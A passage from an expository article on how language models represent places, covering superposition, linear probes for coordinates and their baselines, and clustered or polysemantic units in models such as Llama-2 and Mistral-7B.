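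Composition and superposition trade off because they use the same limited set of activation patterns. A set of *m* on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so *n* can't exceed *m*. If only one item is ever present, the same units can distinguish 2ᵐ items. Olah points out that a network can mix the two strategies when features are sparse, because many combinations then never occur, which frees their patterns for other uses. No town is in both Wales and Peru, so a model could combine country features with place-type features and still let the country directions overlap.

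In theory, composition can distinguish many places with few attributes. Fifteen yes-or-no attributes have 32,768 combinations, enough for every place in a fairly large gazetteer. But real places often share attributes. Cardiff and Swansea are both Welsh cities and ports, so telling them apart would take further attributes or a precise position. Many facts are also specific to one place. Nobody could work out from Swansea's country, size or coastline that Dylan Thomas was born there. To store such facts, a model needs some way of picking out Swansea alone, which is the best reason to expect a presence code, at least for well-known places.

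### Counting 20,343 places

De Sabbata and colleagues used a gazetteer to study Mistral-7B, a language model with 4,096 activations at each of the points they examined. They took 20,343 populated places, with 6,294 in the United Kingdom, 9,959 in Italy and 4,090 in four north-eastern US states. The table compares the lengths of several lists with the model's 4,096 dimensions, on the assumption that the model represents every item as a separate feature.

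| Features | Number | Must they overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates on the globe | 3 | No |
| Countries and territories | 249 | No |
| Places in the four US states | 4,090 | No, but only six dimensions remain |
| Places in the United Kingdom | 6,294 | Yes |
| Places in all three areas | 20,343 | Yes |

A presence code for all 20,343 places has about five directions per dimension, so WᵀW can't be invertible. A value code for the same places has three features, no matter how many places the gazetteer lists.

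The overlap that a presence code requires is small. For *n* unit vectors in *m* dimensions, the squares of all the entries of WᵀW add up to at least n²/m. The *n* diagonal entries account for *n* of this, so the average squared overlap between different vectors is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The root-mean-square overlap between 20,343 vectors in 4,096 dimensions is at least 0.014, and random directions come close to that minimum, at about 0.016. A presence code for these places would be in superposition by definition, because it would have more vectors than dimensions, but most pairs of towns might barely interfere.

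All this assumes that Mistral-7B has a separate feature for each of the 20,343 places, which is doubtful because the list includes every British place in the gazetteer with a recorded population above zero.

### Places with both kinds of code

A model might use both codes. Prieto and colleagues suggest that a language model's representation of a city could include a component for its coordinates, alongside whatever identifies the city. Suppose half of the squared length of each city's unit vector comes from its position on the globe and half from a random direction of its own. The dot product is then about 0.5 for Cardiff and Swansea and about −0.5 for Cardiff and Wellington, which are almost on opposite sides of the Earth. Both are far larger in magnitude than the overlap that crowding requires.

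Garg and colleagues prove that features can still be read when their directions are strongly correlated, as long as the direction used to read each feature is nearly perpendicular to the directions on which the network writes the others. Here, a later neuron could read Cardiff along the part of its vector that is unique to Cardiff, and Swansea would typically add a false signal of only about 0.016. A researcher who compared the full vectors would find an overlap of 0.5 and might attribute it to superposition, although it mostly reflects geography.

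### Whether a correct list exists

The question of superposition has a definite answer only if some lists of features are better than others. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that there may be one correct list. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most *K* feature directions from a much longer list, and that the feature values can be recovered from the vector. They prove that any shorter list that describes every vector exactly must use at least 2*K* features for some inputs. No list can describe all the vectors with fewer than *K* features each.

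Their informal example is a person who always sees trees beside sidewalks and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree on its own and has to say both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk" to describe it. Similarly, a feature for "Welsh city" would be efficient only if the model never had to represent Welsh villages or English cities.

The proof requires every combination of *K* features to occur, and places don't satisfy this because anything in Cardiff is also in Wales. Another theorem covers such hierarchies and predicts that a large enough sparse autoencoder will recover both the broad feature and the narrow one. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using three hierarchies, one of them geographic. Recovery at every level was best in the two largest autoencoder sizes, which supports counting "Wales" and "Cardiff"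 as separate features. However, the theory assumes that features are sparse and never negative, which suits presence codes better than latitude, which every place has.

The method also assumes that features far outnumber dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) notes the same assumption in earlier work with sparse autoencoders. A long list of features found this way is therefore not independent evidence that the model has more features than dimensions.

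### Overlap among places and overlap with everything else

The claim that geographic knowledge is in superposition could mean that geographic features overlap with each other, or that they overlap with the model's other features, such as those for grammar, cooking or tone. Either could be true without the other. Latitude and longitude could be perpendicular to each other while both overlap with a feature for recipes, or a model could pack 20,343 place directions into 500 dimensions that it uses for nothing else.

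We can't tell from the number of other features whether the coordinates share dimensions with them. Three coordinates need only three dimensions, so even a million other features could share the remaining 4,093. We would need experiments to find out whether training separates them this way.

A value code is more sensitive to overlap with other features than a presence code. Suppose latitude runs from −1 at the South Pole to 1 at the North Pole, and 50 unrelated features are active with a value of 1, in random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. Their combined false signal is typically about √(50/4,096) = 0.11, or about ten degrees, which could move Cardiff to the latitude of Barcelona. A threshold of 0.5 would remove this error from a presence code, but a threshold can't correct a latitude, because every value in the range is possible. A model that relies on coordinates would therefore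 do better to keep other features away from the coordinate directions, or to store the coordinates at a larger scale.

Comparing the directions for different places reveals only overlap among places. To detect overlap with other features, researchers have to keep the place fixed and change the rest of the text, for example by putting Cardiff in a sentence about tax and then in one about rugby. If the latitude reading changes, interference is one possible explanation. Another is that rugby is a clue to where the text is set.

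## Reading coordinates out of a model with linear probes

If a model stores position along shared directions, a weighted sum of its activations should recover latitude and longitude. Linear probes test this, and they have produced recognisable maps of the world from several language models. But a probe can also place a town roughly correctly by detecting only its country, so without controls a good score is weak evidence that the model stores coordinates.

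### How to fit a probe

The first step is to collect places with known coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark took theirs from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They note that their list favours English-speaking countries and includes an unusual number of British railway stations. About a quarter of the names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". They changed these to forms like "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read a token that names a state.

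They ran each name through a model and saved the residual stream vector at the name's last token in every layer. These models process text from left to right, so the last token is the first position where the whole name is available.

As before, the probe predicts latitude as ŷ = w·h + b. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training places, where yᵢ is the true latitude of place *i*. A second set of weights does the same for longitude. The term λ‖w‖² penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with more weights than training places could usually fit any labels exactly, even random ones. The vectors in this study had between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, so the danger is real. Researchers choose λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the probe to some of the training places and checking it on the others.

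Choosing the layer requires similar care, because picking the one that does best on the test places inflates the score. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, avoided this by choosing the layer using a separate portion of the training places.

### What R² measures

Most studies report R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

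Here ȳ is the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average for every place scores 0, and predictions worse than that get a negative score.

A probe with a high R² can still make large errors on a world map. If longitudes have a standard deviation of 70 degrees, an R² of 0.9 corresponds to a typical error of 70 × √0.1, or about 22 degrees, which is the difference in longitude between Cardiff and Budapest.

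Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each R² with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score possible from some simple part of the input, such as the words in the name. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The useful quantity is then

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one on geography, by comparing their results with baselines that used only the input text. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

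An untrained network can serve as another baseline. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for predicting the coordinates of Manhattan intersections from a trained transformer, and 0.534 from one with the same architecture and random weights. The probe could therefore predict over half of the variation in the coordinates from the untrained network.

### Which places to hold out

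The simplest split sets aside a random fifth of the places for testing. This shows whether the probe works on new places, but most of those will be in countries that are also in the training set. The latitude probe built from country features, described in the previous section, would do well even though it contains no information about position within a country.

Holding out a whole country from the probe's training data is a harder test. If a model had only a separate, perpendicular direction for each country, the direction for Peru would be perpendicular to everything the probe had learned from other countries, so the probe would give Peruvian towns a default position. Doing better requires information that Peru shares with other countries. This could be a coordinate, but a feature for "South America" or "Spanish-speaking" would also help.

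Holding out a continent also removes most of those regional clues. The probe then has to extrapolate to latitudes or longitudes that may not appear in its training data.

### Early results and the effect of model size

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name into short sentences such as "She moved to X" and averaged the activations from the last four layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, all small models by current standards. They compared these with Word2Vec, a static word embedding. They also trained probes on randomly shuffled coordinates and reported how much lower the real probe's error was, as a proportion of the shuffled probe's error.

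With a linear probe, this reduction was 0.56 for the large version of BERT, 0.50 for Word2Vec and 0.36 for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec did best, at 0.67. The average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the probes could identify a continent but not much more. Liétard and colleagues concluded that these models encode limited geographic information and that the newer ones have little advantage over Word2Vec.

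Gurnee and Tegmark got much better results in 2023 from Llama-2, a family of open language models with up to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the R² on held-out places at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

| Places and probe | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, linear | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| World, nonlinear | 0.897 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| United States, linear | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
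| New York City, linear | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

The nonlinear probe, a network with 256 neurons, scored less than 0.03 higher than the linear probe for world places. A weighted sum could therefore recover nearly all the information that either probe found. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, which suggests that the models assemble information about a place over several steps.

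"Language Models Represent Space and Time" tests generalisation by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data and measuring a proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random predictions score 0.5. For the 70B model, the error was 0.071 when the country was included and 0.164 when it was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong absolute position. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to chance. The paper calls the results for countries weak evidence of a learned map, and acknowledges that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce them too.

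In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) repeated the world experiment on many smaller models. Even tiny ones produced recognisable maps, and R² rose with size in every family. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more weights. To check whether this explained the trend, the researchers joined each vector to a copy of itself. This doubled the probe's weights without adding information, and the probe did slightly worse.

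Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but they became more unequal between countries. A place's population made no difference to probe accuracy, but accuracy correlated mildly with how often the country's name appeared in a sample of the training text. This correlation fits the prediction that networks give less room to rarer features, but it would also appear if models had fewer chances to learn about rarely mentioned countries.

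The prompt had little effect in the Llama-2 experiments, even when it asked directly for the coordinates, but it mattered a lot in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille's 2026 comparison of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They trained probes on 100 French towns and tested them on 900 others. Prompts that asked where the town was gave consistently better results than the name alone, and prompts that asked for its coordinates usually did best. They used only the final layer, which may explain the difference from the Llama-2 results, since that layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next word. Storing the model's parameters with only four bits each consistently made the probes less accurate.

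### How much static word embeddings already contain

Barenholtz asked how much of the Llama-2 result a probe could get from word associations alone. He used the same 39,585 places and the same train-test split, but replaced the activation vectors with static word embeddings, averaging the vectors for the words in each name. These averages gave an R² of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 reported for Llama-2. Llama-2-7B covers about 71% of the gap between the fastText score and a perfect R² of 1. The highest achievable R² is probably below 1, because some names belong to several places.

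Word vectors can predict coordinates because people write differently about different regions. In GloVe, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places are closer to the names of American universities. The names of southern places are closer to words like "dengue". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such geographic maps mathematically from how often words occur together.

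Barenholtz then extracted activations from Llama-2-7B and from Pythia-2.8B, a smaller open model. Probes on Llama-2-7B closely matched the published score. At the model's input, before any layer had processed the name, R² was 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude. Averaging the input vectors of all the tokens in a name raised these scores only to 0.53 and 0.60. Most of Llama-2's advantage therefore comes from its processing of the name.

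To find out what this processing adds, he calculated the R² of a predictor that is given each place's country and always outputs the average position of that country's training places. It was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's. Replacing each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the correct country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Llama-2's remaining errors therefore came largely from putting places in the wrong country, and most of its lead over static vectors came from being better at putting them in the right one.

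Averaged word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a static vector for each Wikipedia article. The next table covers the 5,984 test places with such a vector. The within-country correlation measures how well the predictions order places inside the same country, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Paired figures are for latitude and longitude.

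| Representation | R² | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

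The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends heavily on the worst errors, so Pythia's errors are probably fairly small for most towns and very large for a few. The article vectors also have an advantage because each one is already tied to a specific place, which a language model has to infer from the name. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list. Their results show that fixed word associations can support a score of 0.79, but not that Pythia relies on the same information.

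Order within countries was poor for every representation, partly because a worldwide probe minimises its error mainly by getting countries right. Differences between countries make up 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% in longitude. When Barenholtz removed everything in the Llama-2 activations that a linear map could predict from the country, and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlations rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what static vectors contained beyond the country lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore has some information about position within countries that these static vectors lack.

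Such information barely affects a worldwide score. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation within countries, but that variation is only 4% of the total, so R² rises by about 0.01.

The American results support the same conclusion, since the probe reached an R² of 0.80 with Llama-2-7B on places that are all in one country. However, states may play the role there that countries play worldwide, and Barenholtz did not run his baseline on those places. Models can also give quite precise positions in writing when asked. Decoupes and Guille found that the best model they tested, Mistral-Small-24B, had a mean error of 87 kilometres for French towns.

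A static baseline can't show whether a model uses the information that a probe reads. Barenholtz leaves aside experiments that change activations to measure the effect on a model's output, as well as Gurnee and Tegmark's findings about single neurons. The largest transformer he tested was Llama-2-7B, released in 2023, so newer and larger models may contain more than he found.

### Leaving out a continent

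Barenholtz also trained probes with each of five continents left out in turn. The table shows the median errors in degrees of latitude and longitude.

| Continent left out | Word2Vec | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 23.6 / 28.4 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 16.0 / 144.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 9.7 / 90.2 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 38.1 / 32.4 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 59.6 / 176.1 | 54.4 / 147.8 |

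Over all five continents combined, R² for latitude and longitude was −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2, −0.40 and −0.94 with Word2Vec, and −0.03 and −0.68 with the article vectors. Every representation did worse than predicting the average. With a random split of the same places, Llama-2 scored 0.89 on both coordinates.

This result is compatible with the better-than-chance results for held-out countries. When only Peru is missing, the training data still include Ecuador, Bolivia and Chile, so the probe can place Peru among its neighbours. Without the Americas, the probe has hardly any examples from the western half of the map.

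The longitude errors are less damning than they look. Suppose a model stores perfect coordinates on a globe, so that a place on the equator at longitude θ has the coordinates cos θ and sin θ. If we train a linear probe on longitudes between 0 and 150 degrees, it might learn

75 − 75 cos θ + 20 sin θ

which is accurate to within about ten degrees over that range. At −90 degrees, the longitude of the Galápagos Islands, it gives 55, an error of 145 degrees. A model with a perfect globe could therefore fail this test about as badly as Llama-2 did. The failure doesn't suggest that Llama-2 has a globe, because a probe that knew nothing about the Americas would also make huge errors.

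The latitude errors are harder to explain away. Height above the plane of the equator increases with latitude at every longitude, so a probe reading that coordinate should place Europe fairly accurately even if Europe was left out of its training data. Llama-2's median error for Europe was 34 degrees, enough to move Cardiff to the Sahara. Either the model has no such coordinate, or the probe relied on other clues that happened to predict latitude on the continents it was trained on.

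### Whether longitude forms a circle

Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, so a linear probe has to place neighbours like Fiji and Samoa at opposite ends of a line. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether a model might instead represent longitude as a circle.

They used a Google model that turns a text into a single vector, and no trained probe. Their method subtracts the vectors of example places at one end of a range from those at the other end, adds up the differences to get an axis, and ranks other places by how closely their vectors align with it. They applied it to well-known cities, divided into three arcs. For each arc, they compared this order with the true one using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.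 They also calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores and the cities' positions in the true order.

| Arc | Kendall's τ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 0.79 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 0.848 | 0.931 |

The third arc crosses the jump in longitude in the Pacific. If the vectors contained only a straight line of longitude, an axis from Tokyo to Manhattan would separate the two sides of the Pacific correctly but reverse the order within each side. With the same number of cities on each side, τ would then be close to zero. The actual τ of 0.848 is evidence that the vectors contain more than a straight line of longitude.

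The experiment is much weaker evidence for a circle. In a circle, all three arcs would lie in the same plane and join at their ends, but the experiment ordered each arc separately. Los Angeles might be placed closer to Tokyo than Boston is because texts connect it more often with Asia. The researchers also included the country in each text, as in "Manhattan, United States", so part of the order may come from the country names. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circular representation, and they are running further experiments. A stronger test would train one probe to predict both the sine and the cosine of longitude and then apply it to a held-out stretch of the Pacific.

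### What a successful probe shows about superposition

Even a perfect probe score would show only that a place's position can be read linearly from the model's activations, which is possible whether or not the directions that represent features overlap. Prieto and colleagues call the overlapping case "linear superposition".

The country-average result shows that a high probe score doesn't establish that a model stores coordinates. Imagine a model with 4,096 dimensions that stores no coordinates, only perpendicular directions for 249 countries and a random direction for each of 20,000 towns, so the town directions must overlap. Its vector for Cardiff is the sum of the directions for the United Kingdom and Cardiff, both of length one. A probe that reads latitude from the country directions needs a weight vector whose length is about √249, or 16, standard deviations of latitude. Cardiff's own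 direction then adds an error of typically 16/√4,096 = 0.25 standard deviations. Knowing the country would give an R² of about 0.96, and errors of this size would lower it by about 0.06, to roughly 0.90. Llama-2 scored between 0.88 and 0.91, which is consistent with this imaginary model, but a model with two clean coordinate directions and patchy knowledge of the world could get the same result.

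Like the network that learned compass directions between cities, the probe could not work on held-out places if each place had only its own unrelated direction. The models must therefore have some features that places share, though these could be coordinates, countries, regions or something else.

A language model may have quite a few geographic features. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that searches for the smooth functions of position that are easiest to predict from the activations, instead of targeting latitude and longitude. Applied to Llama-2-7B's activations for 17,381 American places, it found many such functions, some more predictable than the coordinates themselves. Modell rotated the 32 best functions to make them easier to interpret, and many of the resulting functions were concentrated on single states. They look more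 like overlapping regions on a map than a pair of axes. But 4,096 dimensions can easily hold 32 features in orthogonal directions. Modell also uses "superposition" for any representation in which the vectors for different concepts add up, so his title does not imply that features outnumber dimensions.

A poor score is equally ambiguous. Llama-2-7B's R² of 0.22 for New York might mean that the model stores little information about the city's buildings, or that it packs the information too tightly for a linear probe to read. The nonlinear probe did no better, at 0.20, which makes the first explanation more likely, though its 256 neurons might also be too few to extract the information.

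We also can't measure overlap by comparing the probe's weight vectors for latitude and longitude. Ridge regression adjusts these vectors to reduce interference from anything that would make the prediction less accurate, so they may differ a lot from the directions the network uses to represent position.

In the Llama-2 experiments, the probes became noticeably less accurate when Gurnee and Tegmark put ten random tokens in front of each name, and the size of the drop surprised them. The cause may be interference, with features of the random tokens overlapping the directions the probe reads, as superposition would predict. But the random text may also have made it harder for the model to recognise the name as a place, leaving less information for the probe to read.

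## Examining single units for place information

A linear probe combines thousands of dimensions, so its score doesn't show what any one of them responds to. To find out, researchers run thousands of place names through a model, record one unit's value for each name and plot the values on a map. If a unit responds to Wales, for example, the Welsh towns stand out on its map. Superposition is one possible explanation for a unit that responds to several distant areas, but there are others.

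### Measuring clustering with Moran's I

A model has too many units for anyone to inspect every map, so researchers use a statistic called Moran's I to pick out those whose values cluster in space. For *n* places with values xᵢ and average x̄,

I = (n/T) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here wᵢⱼ is 1 if places *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and T is the sum of all these weights. A pair of neighbours adds a positive amount if their values are on the same side of the average, and a negative amount if they are on opposite sides.

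Suppose four places lie in a row and have the values 1, 1, 0, 0. The average is 0.5, so the three pairs of neighbours contribute 0.25, −0.25 and 0.25. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the total is 0.5 and T is 6. The squared deviations add up to 1, so I = (4/6) × 0.5 = 0.33. With the values 1, 0, 1, 0, every pair contributes −0.25, so I = (4/6) × (−1.5) = −1.

If location makes no difference, the expected value is −1/(n − 1), which is almost zero when there are thousands of places. The score also depends on how we weight the neighbours. If we scale the weights so that each place's weights add up to 1, which is common, the first example scores 0.5 instead of 0.33.

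Patterns of different shapes can score close to 1, such as a steady rise from south to north, as in a value code for latitude, or a single patch covering Wales, as in a presence code. A unit can also get a fairly high score without being mainly geographic. If a third of its variation follows a smooth pattern with an I of 0.9, and the rest has nothing to do with location, the unit scores about 0.3. A local version of the statistic compares each place with its neighbours to show where the clusters are.

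### Clustered dimensions in Mistral-7B

De Sabbata and colleagues applied this method to Mistral-7B in a study released in May 2025 and published in 2026. They used the 20,343 British, Italian and American places described earlier. Each prompt consisted of a place name and its region, which was a country of the United Kingdom, an Italian province or a US state. They added the region because many place names are ambiguous. There is a Liverpool in New York State, for example, and a Verona in New Jersey.

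De Sabbata and colleagues recorded 4,096 values per token at layers 7, 15 and 31, counting from zero, and averaged them over all the tokens in the prompt. They calculated Moran's I for each dimension, separately for the three areas, to look for clustering in at least one of them. Of the 12,288 dimensions in the three layers, 1,841 (15%) had a Moran's I of at least 0.3 with a p-value below 0.01. The table describes the four dimensions they chose as examples.

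| Layer | Rank by Moran's I in its layer | United Kingdom | United States | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2nd | High in Northern Ireland | High in New York State | Rises from north to south |
| 15 | 6th | High in Northern Ireland | High in New York State | Rises from north to south |
| 15 | 2nd | High in East Anglia and the East Midlands, lower in the largest cities | Lower in New York City and Philadelphia | Changes gradually from north to south |
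| 31 | 1st | High in Northern Ireland, mostly low elsewhere | High in New York State, low in Pennsylvania | Patchwork of high and low |

Northern Ireland and New York State have no obvious connection, so De Sabbata and colleagues describe these dimensions as polysemantic. They conclude that the superposition hypothesis "might hold for geographical information" and later that their results are consistent with it.

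The dimension may have high values in both Northern Ireland and New York because it responds to the length of the label. Both labels have two words, whereas England, Scotland, Wales, Pennsylvania and Connecticut are single words. This explanation is easy to check, because such a dimension would also have high values in New Jersey.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

Even if the areas are unrelated, a model can produce such maps without any overlap between features. Suppose it has two features, "in Northern Ireland" and "in New York State", each with its own dimension. If we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, they become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the activation vectors change as follows.

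| Place | Original vector | Rotated vector |
|---|---|---|
| Belfast | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Buffalo | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Cardiff | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both dimensions now respond to both features. The second is high in Northern Ireland and New York State and zero elsewhere, much like the examples from Mistral-7B. But the two directions are still at right angles, because their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. A later neuron that takes the dot product with the first direction still gets 1 for Belfast and 0 for Buffalo. The two dimensions hold two features without interference or superposition. Shi and colleagues use the same rotation to explain why they define superposition by the overlap between directions rather than by neurons' responses.

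The argument also holds in 4,096 dimensions. A model could store 4,096 features at right angles to each other, and after a random rotation nearly every dimension would respond to nearly every feature.

For the same reason, 1,841 clustered dimensions don't imply 1,841 geographic features. A single direction for latitude can have a non-zero entry in every dimension. Each dimension would then rise or fall from north to south, and would pass the threshold if latitude accounted for enough of its variation.

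### Whether the dimensions are neurons

This objection would be weaker if the recorded values came from neurons, which have a privileged basis. De Sabbata and colleagues call the units neurons, but they recorded the values after a layer's attention step and before its neurons, so no activation function had acted on those values.

However, the values have passed through a normalisation step, which divides the vector by its overall size and multiplies each dimension by a learned constant. Neither operation creates a privileged basis, because dividing by the size gives the same result whichever way we rotate the axes, and the weights that read the vector could absorb the constants. Multiplying a dimension by a constant also doesn't change its Moran's I.

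The recorded values are therefore dimensions of a rescaled residual stream. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) expect polysemantic units there even without superposition. They allow that the residual stream's dimensions may not be completely arbitrary, because the training algorithm may favour some axes.

We could test how much the axes matter by multiplying all the recorded vectors by a random rotation matrix and recalculating Moran's I. If the rotated dimensions had similar scores and responded to equally odd combinations of areas, the maps of the original dimensions would mean very little. If the original dimensions had more extreme scores, the model's own axes would be special in some way, but this wouldn't show that features outnumber dimensions. Anyone can run this check using *Data for "Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models"*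 (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025), which includes a link to the code.

### Region names in the prompts

The clustering may come partly from the prompts. The prompts for places in New York State all contain the words "New York", and because the researchers averaged over tokens, these words contribute to every recorded value. If two of a prompt's five tokens belong to the region's name, they make up 40% of the average.

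A dimension that responds only to the word "York" can therefore get a very high score. In a row of a hundred towns, for example, the first fifty might be labelled "New York" and the rest "Pennsylvania", so that the dimension has a value of 1 for the first fifty and 0 for the rest. Only one pair of neighbours would differ, and Moran's I would be 97/99, or about 0.98. The dimension would get this score even if the model had never encountered any of the towns.

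De Sabbata and colleagues expected some similarity within named regions, so they looked for patterns on other scales. Their best example is the change from northern to southern Italy, because the prompts named provinces but not the north or south. This gradient suggests that the model associates province names with broader parts of the country. However, a dimension with one value per province would produce the same gradient without distinguishing towns within a province.

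The cluster in East Anglia and the East Midlands is more interesting because the word "England", which ended every prompt for an English place, cannot explain it. The model may connect these places because it has information about where they are, but spelling could also explain part of the pattern. Village names ending in "-by" and "-thorpe" are common in parts of eastern England, and a dimension that responds to those endings would form a cluster there and have low values in London, Birmingham, Liverpool and Manchester. Moving state names to the front, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, would not remove these spelling clues.

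### Word pairs that share neurons

The best early evidence of superposition among neurons in language models came from pairs of words. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to study seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These probes are linear classifiers limited to a small number *k* of neurons, so they show which neurons carry a feature.

The researchers chose 21 word pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "North America". For each pair, they collected 2,000 short texts that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with a different pair containing one of the two words. Many single neurons distinguished the two sets of texts almost perfectly.

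When the researchers ran a much wider range of text through the models, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and to the fragment "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who looked only at those 20 would have misjudged the range of text it responds to.

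Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but mostly not to other pairs containing "social" or "security". Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, some more strongly than to "social security". But the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed, because the unrelated phrases rarely activated all three strongly.

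Elhage and colleagues trained a small network that shows how such a code can work. It had five neurons and ten features, and when each feature was active on at most 4% of inputs, every feature got its own pair of neurons, which used all ten possible pairs. Suppose the features are places and an active neuron has a value of 1. Cardiff activates neurons 1 and 2, Lima activates 3 and 4, and Osaka activates 1 and 3. The sum of neurons 1 and 2 is then 2 for Cardiff and at most 1 for any other place, because two different pairs share at most one neuron. Each neuron is active for four of the ten places, so a map of its values would show four unrelated locations.

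This code fails when Cardiff and Lima are both present, because neurons 1 and 3 are then both active and the network also detects Osaka. Word pairs, including two-word place names like "New York", largely avoid the problem because only one pair can end at any given token. The early layers of a language model may therefore recognise many place names with shared neurons, even if later layers store the places' locations in some other way.

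Gurnee and colleagues checked whether they had merely found features that didn't line up with the neurons, as in the rotation example. They mixed the neurons' values using random matrices and compared the 50 best mixtures with the 50 best neurons. Single neurons predicted the word pairs better, so the neurons' own axes matter. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers also tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. The researchers had expected this from a simplified model of how a network could recognise many word pairs with few neurons.

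Their evidence that features outnumber neurons is less direct. They argue that GPT-3, a large model from 2020, probably has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly five million), and that text contains an enormous number of rare phrases. This is plausible, but they did not count features, and the 21 word pairs are far fewer than the neurons in any of these models.

A probe may also need several neurons for a simpler reason than superposition. For example, a probe for "in the United Kingdom" might have to combine separate neurons for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Researchers can recognise this case because only one of the four would be active for most places. Composition is harder to rule out. If a model represents a Welsh port using one neuron for Wales and another for ports, both would be active together, as they could be under superposition.

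### Neurons that respond to location

Some neurons appear to have a single, partly geographic role. Gurnee and colleagues found one that activates on French text. When they set it to zero in the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average and the loss on other text barely changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, so it's unclear whether it represents the language or something broader. Another neuron's average activation for each token in the vocabulary suggests that it responds to Canada, though it first seemed to identify hockey players.

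Later in 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons that respond to location across the whole map. They compared the direction their linear probe had learned with the weights of each neuron in the Llama-2 models, and selected neurons that read from or write to a similar direction. They projected the activation vectors for the places in their dataset onto these neurons' weights. The projections followed the places' true coordinates fairly well, for cities as well as for natural landmarks and buildings. Gurnee and Tegmark call these neurons "space neurons".

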